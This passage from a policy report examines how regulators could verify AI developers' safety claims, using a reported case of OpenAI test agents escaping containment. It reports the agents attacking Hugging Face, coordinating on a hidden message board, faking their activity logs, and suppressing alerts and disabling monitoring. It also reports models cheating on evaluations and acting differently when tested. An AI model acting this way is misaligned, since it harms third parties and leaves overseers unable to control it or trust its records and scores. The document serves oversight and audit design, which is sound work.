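Even a compulsory report would have needed little more than a date and a brief summary, according to Arnold and Llerena. OpenAI's voluntary statement in July probably went further, but it left out much of what outsiders wanted to know, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how the company detected the attack and whether anything similar had happened before.

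### What METR and Redwood Research added

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, investigate what its agents had done. Their findings, published on 26 August, revealed much more than the company's July statement. About 1,200 agents had found an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Mission Local reports that the agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

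The fake logs bear directly on whether OpenAI had a duty to report. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that public accounts did not reveal whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. California's official told legislators that the attack fell below the threshold, and 16 days later METR and Redwood published evidence that the agents had tried to hide their actions. The condition about catastrophic risk might still have meant that no report was required. But the state announced its view before the public had some of the most relevant evidence, and that evidence came from an investigation that OpenAI could have refused.

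The investigation also changed the explanation for the attack. In a letter of 4 August, a coalition of state attorneys general wrote that the intrusion was meant to steal an answer key (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. A developer that believed the first explanation might lock away the answers without making the agents any less likely to probe the scoring program.

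OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. According to Mission Local, the investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem.

The period METR and Redwood examined ended when the attack finished on 13 July, so it left out the following week, when OpenAI had yet to trace the attack to its own agents. METR and Redwood could describe what the agents did in great detail but could not say whether OpenAI should have caught the agents sooner. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, praised their report but said it hardly touched on OpenAI's organisational failures. An embedded evaluator with the same restrictions would also be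 unable to judge whether a company should have caught its agents sooner.

### Assurances about monitoring

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging in part that the company's statements about safety were inaccurate because they described safeguards it did not have or did not use. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but it "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

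OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appears to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has ruled on the allegations.

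Even without a ruling, it is fairly clear that a developer's assurances can be honest but wrong. According to the complaint, OpenAI itself says it learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack. If so, its monitoring missed about two and a half days of hacking by hundreds of agents. The company may sincerely have believed that it was watching its experiments closely, in which case a regulator that looked only for lies would have missed the problem.

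A statement that a company "monitors" its models can also mean several things. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely primarily on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Developers can report only the incidents they detect, so even honest reports have gaps when agents evade monitoring.

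The lawsuit revealed that OpenAI knew of many more incidents than the public did. According to the complaint, the company told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that this is OpenAI's own count and not a count of confirmed cyberattacks, so some cases may have been minor. OpenAI would have had to report these cases to California as losses of control only if they injured someone.

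The figure emerged only after Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena, which the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) dates to September. His office says OpenAI still has not answered its detailed questions. According to the complaint, the company responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If the state's description is fair, even officials with subpoena power got little more than the figure and what OpenAI had already told others. New York's new office has no express power to demand records, so it should not expect to get more through voluntary requests.

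The caption of Bonta's complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. One advantage of the older laws for him is that they cover misleading business statements unrelated to catastrophic risk. Another is that the state is asking the court to order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests models. The fines are much smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation, OpenAI's two named entities would owe $400,000 together, although a court could count violations in other ways.

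### One model, two truthful scores

A developer can run a test and report the result accurately, yet still leave the reader with little idea of what the model can do. For example, in June 2026 METR published an estimate of the length of tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

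The higher figure is about 24 times the lower one, a difference between a day and a half of working time and nearly seven weeks. Arnold and Llerena recount that METR had found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. In one case, a model that was supposed to update a web app took a screenshot of a fake version instead.

In a hypothetical test, a model attempts 20 difficult tasks. It completes six honestly, cheats on eight and fails the other six. It scores 30% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 70% if the tester counts it as success, and 50% (six of 12) if the tester excludes the attempts that involved cheating. The developer could truthfully report any of these scores, but if its safety framework requires extra safeguards above 60%, only the 70% score would trigger them.

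The right way to score a test depends on its purpose. A customer who wants to know whether the model can do a week's programming should count a faked app as a failure. An official worried about hacking may learn more from how the model cheated than from the tasks it completed, especially if the model broke into the scoring program. METR usefully published both figures. If a law requires only "the results" of an assessment, the developer can choose which figure to report, and either would pass an accuracy check.

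This is a failure of quality. The tester correctly recorded what happened, but cheating distorted the results too easily for the test to measure the intended ability. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring developers to report how often the model cheated and how the score changes when those attempts are counted differently, but it would still have to decide which score to use.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

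The first prominent complaint under SB 53 concerned a similar gap in measurement. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it classified as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. Nolan (2026) reports both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

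OpenAI answered that it had complied with the law. It said the framework required those safeguards only when a high hacking risk accompanied "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The company admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. Calvin, of Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

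Even under OpenAI's reading of the framework, someone has to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company says there is no definitive way to measure such autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its internal experts. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The two sides could disagree without either having lied. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI ran its substitute tests and still be unable to say whether the framework required the safeguards.

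The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Prosecutors often have good reasons for this, but it means other developers can't tell whether the state accepts OpenAI's reading of the law or has not looked at it. The Midas Project, the watchdog, can't sue under SB 53. In August the chair of the California Assembly's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

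If a court agreed with the Midas Project, it would find that OpenAI broke the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the extra safeguards its framework required. But OpenAI could have legally released the same model without them by rewriting the framework first. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, acknowledged this when he complained about how little SB 53 requires. Accurate reporting and good testing can't settle whether a model with GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking ability should have those safeguards.

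### Testing a model without its safeguards

The Hugging Face attack shows a different gap in what the law requires. For the evaluation, OpenAI's researchers had turned off the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking. This was sensible because refusals can hide what a model can do.

A better test can therefore be more dangerous to run. Once the classifiers are off, public safety depends on keeping the model inside the test environment and noticing quickly when it gets out. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its security practices but does not specify how secure a test environment must be. OpenAI could have described its environment accurately and tested hacking ability very well, and the environment might still have been too weak to contain the model.

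According to Engadget, OpenAI has since asked California to use SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for serious incidents and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

The proposal defines a serious incident as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls "and compromise the third party's confidential information". A developer might therefore not have to watch for an agent that could deface a public website or shut down a service without reading confidential information. Replacing "and" with "or" would cover those cases, and legislators who accept a developer's help should check the wording at this level of detail.

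### Findings against the developer's own interest

Developers have also published a good deal of information that reflects badly on them. OpenAI disclosed that its agents could suppress the alerts meant to catch them. About a month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. On 16 September it adopted a framework for disclosing incidents, promising to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". Anthropic announced its three breaches although SB 53 did not require it to report them.

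A developer's own tests can also change its decisions. In September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Delaying a flagship model is expensive, so the decision is much stronger evidence of good faith than a published promise, and it counters the cynical view that developers run safety tests only for show.

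These examples suggest that self-reports contain information a regulator would struggle to get any other way. Only OpenAI could count its 80 losses of control, and nobody outside the company could have run its tests on an unreleased model without its help. The examples don't establish how often developers act on bad results, since outsiders rarely hear about a worrying test that a company ignored.

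OpenAI's disclosures have also given its opponents material to use against it. Bonta's complaint cites the company's October report on disabled monitoring and its later research on supervision, according to the Associated Press. A prosecutor can hardly ignore a company's own admissions, but lawyers at other developers will have noticed, and some may advise against publishing similar findings. Arnold and Llerena warn that under voluntary reporting, companies that disclose more face greater scrutiny than those that cooperate less.

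Arnold and Llerena suggest letting developers file some reports in anonymised or combined form, so that nobody suffers for finding a problem. That would protect candid companies, but it would also hide which developer had 80 incidents and which had two. A regulator could instead receive the names confidentially and publish only totals. Either way, Arnold and Llerena want the law to set minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that companies could not gain by skipping them.

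## How a report of safety practices can be verified

Running a safety test leaves traces. A biological test, for example, uses computing time, produces a file of answers and usually ends with someone sending the score to a manager. Outsiders can verify a developer's claim about a test by working out what traces it should have left and then looking for them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how reviewers could do this for a company's whole safety framework. Before it was published, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had promised to commission such reviews.

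Such a review doesn't settle whether the company's promises were good enough, though verifiers who repeat a test may notice that it is weak.

### Turning a claim into records

The invented claim used earlier, "We test every model for help with biological weapons before staff use it," is loosely worded, so verifiers could first ask the developer to define its terms in writing. The answers might produce a stricter claim that is either true or false for any given model version: "Before anyone outside the testing team could use a model version, the team ran the third edition of our biology test on it and recorded the score."

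Homewood and colleagues recommend breaking broad promises into yes-or-no items, which auditors call controls. In their example, a company promises to keep its safety case accurate after it releases a model. Reviewers can't easily check that directly, but they can check whether the company has named two people to monitor the safety case, meets about it after every release and reviews the threats every quarter. The choice of controls matters because a company could hold every meeting and still fail to notice that its safety case was out of date.

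Some promises are worded too loosely to check. In its 2025 framework, Anthropic said that it "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, a promise it would keep whether or not it consulted anyone. Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies instead specify what would trigger a consultation. Until companies do, reviewers should list the promises they couldn't test, so that readers don't assume the company kept them.

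Once the claim is clear, verifiers ask for the records that would exist if it were true. For the biological test, these include the model's raw answers, the computing cluster's log of the job and the message reporting the score. They also need records showing when each employee could first use the model.

Verifiers should start with a list of the models that employees used and look for a test of each. If they start with the folder of test results instead, every model they find will have a test, and they will miss the untested ones. The list should come from the access system or the computing records, because the testing team may not know about a model that another team recently fine-tuned.

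### Checking what the records leave out

Verifiers can't check everything at a developer with hundreds of model versions, so they have to sample. They should choose the sample themselves and announce it late, so that the company has little time to clean up its records. If they find an error, they should examine more records of the same kind to learn whether it was isolated.

Records may also describe a procedure that nobody follows. Verifiers can ask an engineer to show them how she would get a new model approved for staff use, and compare that with the written policy. They can also ask several colleagues separately when they first used a particular model. If three people remember using it in February but the log dates its test to 3 March, the developer needs to explain the discrepancy.

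Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may hold back in interviews. Some fear retaliation or think that speaking up will change nothing, and others worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. Employees who own shares in the company may also lose money if a bad finding delays a release. Private interviews, anonymous surveys and a clear statement of what confidentiality agreements allow can help. Interviews are still worthwhile because employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they haven't raised with senior managers.

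Verifiers should also repeat some of the developer's tests. Brundage and colleagues expect this to show whether the company ran the tests as it described and whether it reported only the most favourable results. The scores will rarely match exactly, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If a company reports 30% on a 200-question test and the verifiers get 36%, the gap may be chance. If they get 50%, the company may have tested a different version, used worse prompts or picked its lowest score from several attempts.

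So far the developer has supplied nearly all the evidence. A better check uses sources it doesn't control, such as a cloud company's bills. Suppose those bills show 100 million hours of chip use, and the developer's known training runs, experiments and customer services account for 80 million. The other 20 million hours may have gone to thousands of small experiments, or some may have gone to a model the company never mentioned. Brundage and colleagues call this compute accounting. They caution that it is technically difficult, and that verifiers in less thorough audits will probably have to accept claims about computing power without checking them. A developer that owns its data centres may not have a cloud company's bills to compare.

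Other outsiders hold useful evidence. OpenAI says it learned from Hugging Face that its agents had attacked the company, so verifiers should ask whether any victims have complained to the developer. If the developer names an outside evaluator in its report, verifiers can ask that evaluator what it tested and for how long.

The verifiers then record whether each claim is true, false or undetermined. Without the last category, they could count a claim as true when evidence is missing. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as they do in some other kinds of audit. The company should be able to correct factual errors before publication, but it should have no say over the conclusions.

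The developer also has to correct any problem the verifiers find. If a test is missing, the developer could block staff from using the model, run the test, correct its public statement and let the verifiers check again. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company could delay certain releases until it complies in the most important areas. A delay would give managers a strong reason to fix the problem quickly, whereas they might leave a recommendation until the next annual review.

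### What would settle each kind of claim

The evidence and access that verifiers need depend on what the developer has claimed.

| The developer's claim | Evidence that would settle it | Access needed | What may remain in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| We ran the test | Raw answers, dated computing logs, records of first use and a repeat of the test | Internal records and the same model version | Whether the test was good enough |
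| Our safeguard works | Attempts by independent experts to defeat it | The system as customers or staff use it, and a version with the safeguard off | Rare failures and new methods of attack |
| We followed our own rule | The dated decision, the evidence the decision-makers saw and their separate accounts of it | Internal documents and staff | Whether they took the evidence seriously |
| We had no incident | Monitoring records, staged incidents and reports from outsiders | Live monitoring systems and records held outside the company | Incidents that nobody detected |

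It is much easier to show that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, accept that tests of a model's behaviour are enough to establish that an ability is present. If a model writes a working attack on a computer system, testers know that it can without looking inside it. If it fails, it may still have the ability, since the testers could have asked badly or stopped too soon.

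Claims about safeguards raise a similar problem. Suppose experts make 300 attempts to get past a filter that blocks biological questions, and every attempt fails. At the usual 95% level of confidence, the filter could still fail as often as about once in 100 attempts. At that rate, about 100 of 10,000 attempts by attackers would succeed. Verifiers should therefore report how many attempts they made and how skilled the testers were, instead of just writing that the safeguard works.

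The experts also need to test the model with the filter off. If it can't answer the biological questions even then, they learn very little from the filter's success. If it answers the questions well, public safety depends heavily on the filter, and the experts should spend more time attacking it.

The best evidence for a claim about governance is often a document that the company has promised to keep. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's promise to document relevant reports to its internal safety advisory group and the group's decision and reasoning. A verifier can ask for that document and compare its date with the model's release date. If the group recorded its reasoning two days after the release, the company may have decided first and justified the decision later. If there is no document, the company has broken its promise to keep one, whether or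 not the group met.

The claim that no incident occurred is the hardest to verify. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers record every safety incident, including near misses, where something went wrong without causing harm. The records would cover who was involved, what caused the incident and how the company responded. Such records help, but a lack of recorded incidents may mean either that none occurred or that nobody noticed them.

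Verifiers can estimate how many incidents a developer's monitoring misses by staging harmless ones. For example, they could have an agent try to reach an outside computer that the verifiers control, and see whether the monitoring raises an alarm. If the monitoring catches 15 of 20 such attempts (75%) and the developer has recorded 12 real incidents, the true number may be nearer 16. That estimate will be too low if real incidents are harder to spot than staged ones, which is likely when an agent is trying to avoid detection. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs during the Hugging Face attack, so verifiers should rely on logs that agents cannot alter.

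### Why the public interface is not enough

Anyone with an account can question a released model cheaply and without permission. Hadfield agrees that outsiders can learn something this way, such as whether a chatbot encourages a user to harm themselves. But they can't see how often real users ask such questions, or which filters and later training affect the answers.

She also points out that a developer may modify the model after outsiders have tested it, or route some requests to a different model. A team might test a model on Monday and publish its findings on Friday, unaware that the company had loosened a filter on Wednesday. Or the company might send easy questions to a cheaper model, so that the team's results describe a mixture of the two. These practices are not necessarily dishonest, since companies often change their products, but readers would be relying on a test of something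 other than the model they are reading about.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to develop a statistical signature for the model they examine, so that they can confirm it is the one in use. In a simple version, auditors would give the same few hundred prompts to the examined model and the one in use, then compare how often each gives particular answers. A large difference would show that something had changed, but the auditors would have to ask the company what.

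The public interface also opens too late for verifiers to prevent harm from a release, and they can't use it to find out what staff were using beforehand. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that limits on the number of requests may prevent testers from gathering enough results.

They describe three deeper forms of access. One is black-box access, in which evaluators send questions to the model and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Evaluators may do this before release and with the safety filters off, so it can be much better than public access.

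Grey-box access adds some information about the model's inner workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. This can make a test much more sensitive. Suppose a model assigns a 5% probability to the correct answer to a dangerous question. An evaluator who asks once and reads only the reply has a 95% chance of seeing a wrong answer, but an evaluator with grey-box access can see the 5% directly. That 5% matters because someone who asks 50 times will probably get the correct answer.

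White-box access is complete access, so evaluators can study the model's internal calculations and retrain it, for instance to remove its refusals and measure what it knows. Charnock and colleagues think black-box access may be enough for a minor update and grey-box access for a large jump in ability. They would consider white-box access when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation's result.

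Access to the model is of limited use without information and time. Evaluators who know how the developer ran its own tests can look for what those tests missed, instead of repeating them by accident. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team that finds a fault in its software late in so short an evaluation has little chance to start again.

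### What different audits cost and catch

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels that cover the whole company as well as its models. They estimate the costs, but with "very high uncertainty".

| Assurance | Typical length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an interface, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
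| Moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs, decision records and staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| High | Several years | Every model, system and relevant employee, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
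| Very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs, computing hardware and sites, at short notice | Methods of evasion that no expert has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

A limited audit could show whether a model helps with known biological tasks, but it couldn't establish whether the hypothetical claim is true, because the auditors would largely accept the company's account of when staff began using the model. A moderate audit could establish this for the model versions it sampled, if the logs were genuine. If managers had forged the logs, it would probably take a high-level audit to detect the forgery.

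A cheap audit can also mislead readers about a company even if it is accurate about one product. A developer may run a well-protected public model alongside research models, versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may examine the best-behaved of these systems and give readers the impression that the rest are similar. An auditor's report should therefore list the systems the auditor did not examine.

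Cost is a poor reason to settle for limited audits of the largest developers. A $1 million audit would cost a developer with $500 million in revenue 0.2% of that revenue, not counting its own staff's time. Moderate audits of five developers would cost about $5 million, roughly half of what New York has reportedly budgeted for carrying out its act.

It is less certain that anyone can yet deliver the higher levels of assurance. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected moderate-assurance audits to become practical in the first half of that year if companies and auditors agreed on common methods and ways to protect secrets. They thought high assurance might follow in early 2027 and very high assurance in late 2027, but only with large investments soon.

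### What a random sample would catch

Suppose a developer's reports contain 200 checkable claims, and inspectors examine 20 of them at random. If ten claims are false, the chance that all ten are left out of the sample is 180/200 × 179/199 × ... × 171/191, or about 34%, so the inspectors have about a 66% chance of examining at least one false claim. If only one claim is false, the chance that they examine it is 10%.

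Suppose the fine for a false claim is $1 million, and a developer that makes one false claim has a 10% chance of paying it. The expected penalty is $100,000. The heaviest state duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, or about $9.6 million a week. For a developer at that threshold, the expected penalty is about 1% of one week's revenue.

The comparison matters if the company could release a model a week earlier by skipping a test and claiming to have run it. The extra week would be worth less than a week's revenue, because not all revenue is profit and some customers would have bought a week later anyway. But if it were worth even 5% of that revenue, or $480,000, the company would come out ahead on average. To deter the false claim at a 10% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $4.8 million.

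This calculation leaves out several things that should make companies more careful. A developer that lied about safety may lose customers, and losing 1% of its annual revenue would cost it $5 million, five times the fine. A false claim could also help victims win a lawsuit if the model later hurt someone. In New York, the maximum fine rises to $3 million for later violations. Many employees would also refuse to lie, whatever the expected penalty.

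Other omissions make the sample look more effective than it is. The 10% figure holds only if inspectors recognise every false claim they examine, and the expected penalty reaches $100,000 only if the state then sues, wins and collects the full fine. If only half of the false claims that inspectors examined led to a fine, the expected penalty would fall to $50,000.

Inspectors can improve their chances by checking all the most important claims and a random sample of the rest. Suppose 15 of the 200 claims bear directly on catastrophic risk, such as whether the company ran its biological and hacking tests, whether it contained its agents during those tests, and what it did when a result crossed a threshold. Inspectors could check all 15, plus 20 of the other 185 at random. They would be certain to examine a false claim about the biological test, and would still have about a 69% chance of finding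 at least one of ten false claims among the rest. This takes 35 checks instead of 20.

If the inspectors could make only 20 checks, they would have five left for the random sample, and the 69% would fall to about 24%, making them much less likely to discover that the company was careless in general. Keeping the 15 chosen checks would still be the better choice, because an undetected error about a model's release date can wait until next year, while a single false claim about a biological test could leave hundreds of people using a dangerous model. The inspectors should choose the 15 themselves, since a developer with something to hide would leave it off the list.

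If an early release were worth the full $9.6 million, a company fined $1 million for skipping a test would still profit, even if inspectors checked every high-stakes claim and caught it every time. Inspectors would need the power to make the company stop using the model until it had run the test, which would remove the advantage of skipping it.

### Employees who know which claim is false

The original sample of 20 leaves 180 claims unexamined, and employees may know which of those are false. Suppose 20 people know that the company skipped a biological test, and each has a 5% chance of telling the authorities. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one tells is 64%. If only three people know, the chance is 14%.

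People in the same office rarely decide independently. They may all trust a manager who says the test was unnecessary, or all hold shares that would lose value if someone spoke up. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found employees may be dishonest together when they share the reward. The 64% figure is therefore more a reason to make it safe for employees to report than a prediction that they will.

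Brundage and colleagues suggest paying bounties to people who reveal theft or computing power that the company hasn't accounted for. A bounty could help an engineer who expects to lose her job, though a portion of a $1 million fine might be worth less than the stock she would give up. An anonymous channel costs less and would help people who mainly fear that colleagues will find out they made a report.

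Inspectors can use a tip to decide where to look, but they still have to check it, because the informant may be mistaken or have a grudge. They also have to avoid exposing her. If they ask for one particular testing log the morning after she reports it, her managers may guess who talked. It would be safer to request the logs for a dozen models, including the one in her tip.

### Secrets and scarce experts

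Developers have good reasons to worry about what verifiers might reveal. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents involving third parties of various kinds at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who can see a model's word probabilities might work out its size and parts of its design. A verifier who works for several developers could also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

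Other industries have ways to reduce these risks. A company can give auditors temporary accounts, record every file they open and keep the most sensitive documents in a room on its own premises. It can also limit each auditor to the evidence needed for their task. The verifiers need protection too, because a developer that watches them work could train its next model on their questions.

Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer chip, may eventually let verifiers run a secret test on a secret model without either side seeing what the other brought. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, but only on small systems not in commercial use. Even before it works on full-sized models, a developer's claim that its secrets prevent any inspection is weak, because banks and defence companies already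 admit auditors under strict rules.

Lack of expertise is a more serious constraint. Homewood and colleagues judge that the four largest accounting firms have long experience of compliance work but little knowledge of frontier AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well but had never conducted a compliance review. Homewood and colleagues propose joint reviews in which accountants trace the records and AI specialists judge the tests.

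A specialist firm that a developer already pays to test its models has a reason to please that developer, and Homewood and colleagues advise companies to choose reviewers who don't sell them other services. There are few specialist firms, so a strict rule against such conflicts of interest could exclude many of the people best able to recognise a weak test. A regulator could instead let these firms advise on the tests of companies that aren't their clients, and have its own staff make the final judgment.

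Even a careful test can't rule out a hidden ability. Seth and Sankarapu point out that a model that behaves differently when tested may leave the same record as one that lacks the ability.

### Powers a registering body would need

An office that registers developers could hire others to do much of this verification, but a company could turn them away unless the law gave the office some power over the company. The European Commission already has several of the necessary powers, while New York's new office has no express right even to demand a testing log.

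The office would need to demand records, including raw test results, access logs and minutes of decisions. Developers would also have to keep these records for several years, because a company can't hand over a log it has deleted. If a company withheld a record without a good reason, the office should be able to treat the related claim as unproven.

To verify a report of safety practices, a regulator would need to enter the company's premises and interview staff in private, sometimes at short notice. An inspector who sees a test environment can find out whether an AI agent could reach the internet from it, which a written description may not reveal. The right to enter should come with strict rules on what inspectors may copy and whom they may tell about what they find.

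The office would also need to test models, or appoint someone to do so, before release and while the developer's staff are using them. The tests should cover versions without refusals or filters as well as the system customers receive. Otherwise the office would be checking the developer's account without having examined the model.

Informants would need a confidential way to reach the office, protection from dismissal and a guarantee that no confidentiality agreement could stop them from reporting. The protection should cover contractors, since outside testers and temporary staff may be the first to notice that a company has skipped a step.

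The office would also need the power to penalise false claims, or to refer them to a body that can. Fines should rise with what the developer stood to gain from the false claim. The office should also be able to order a correction and restrict the model until the developer complies.
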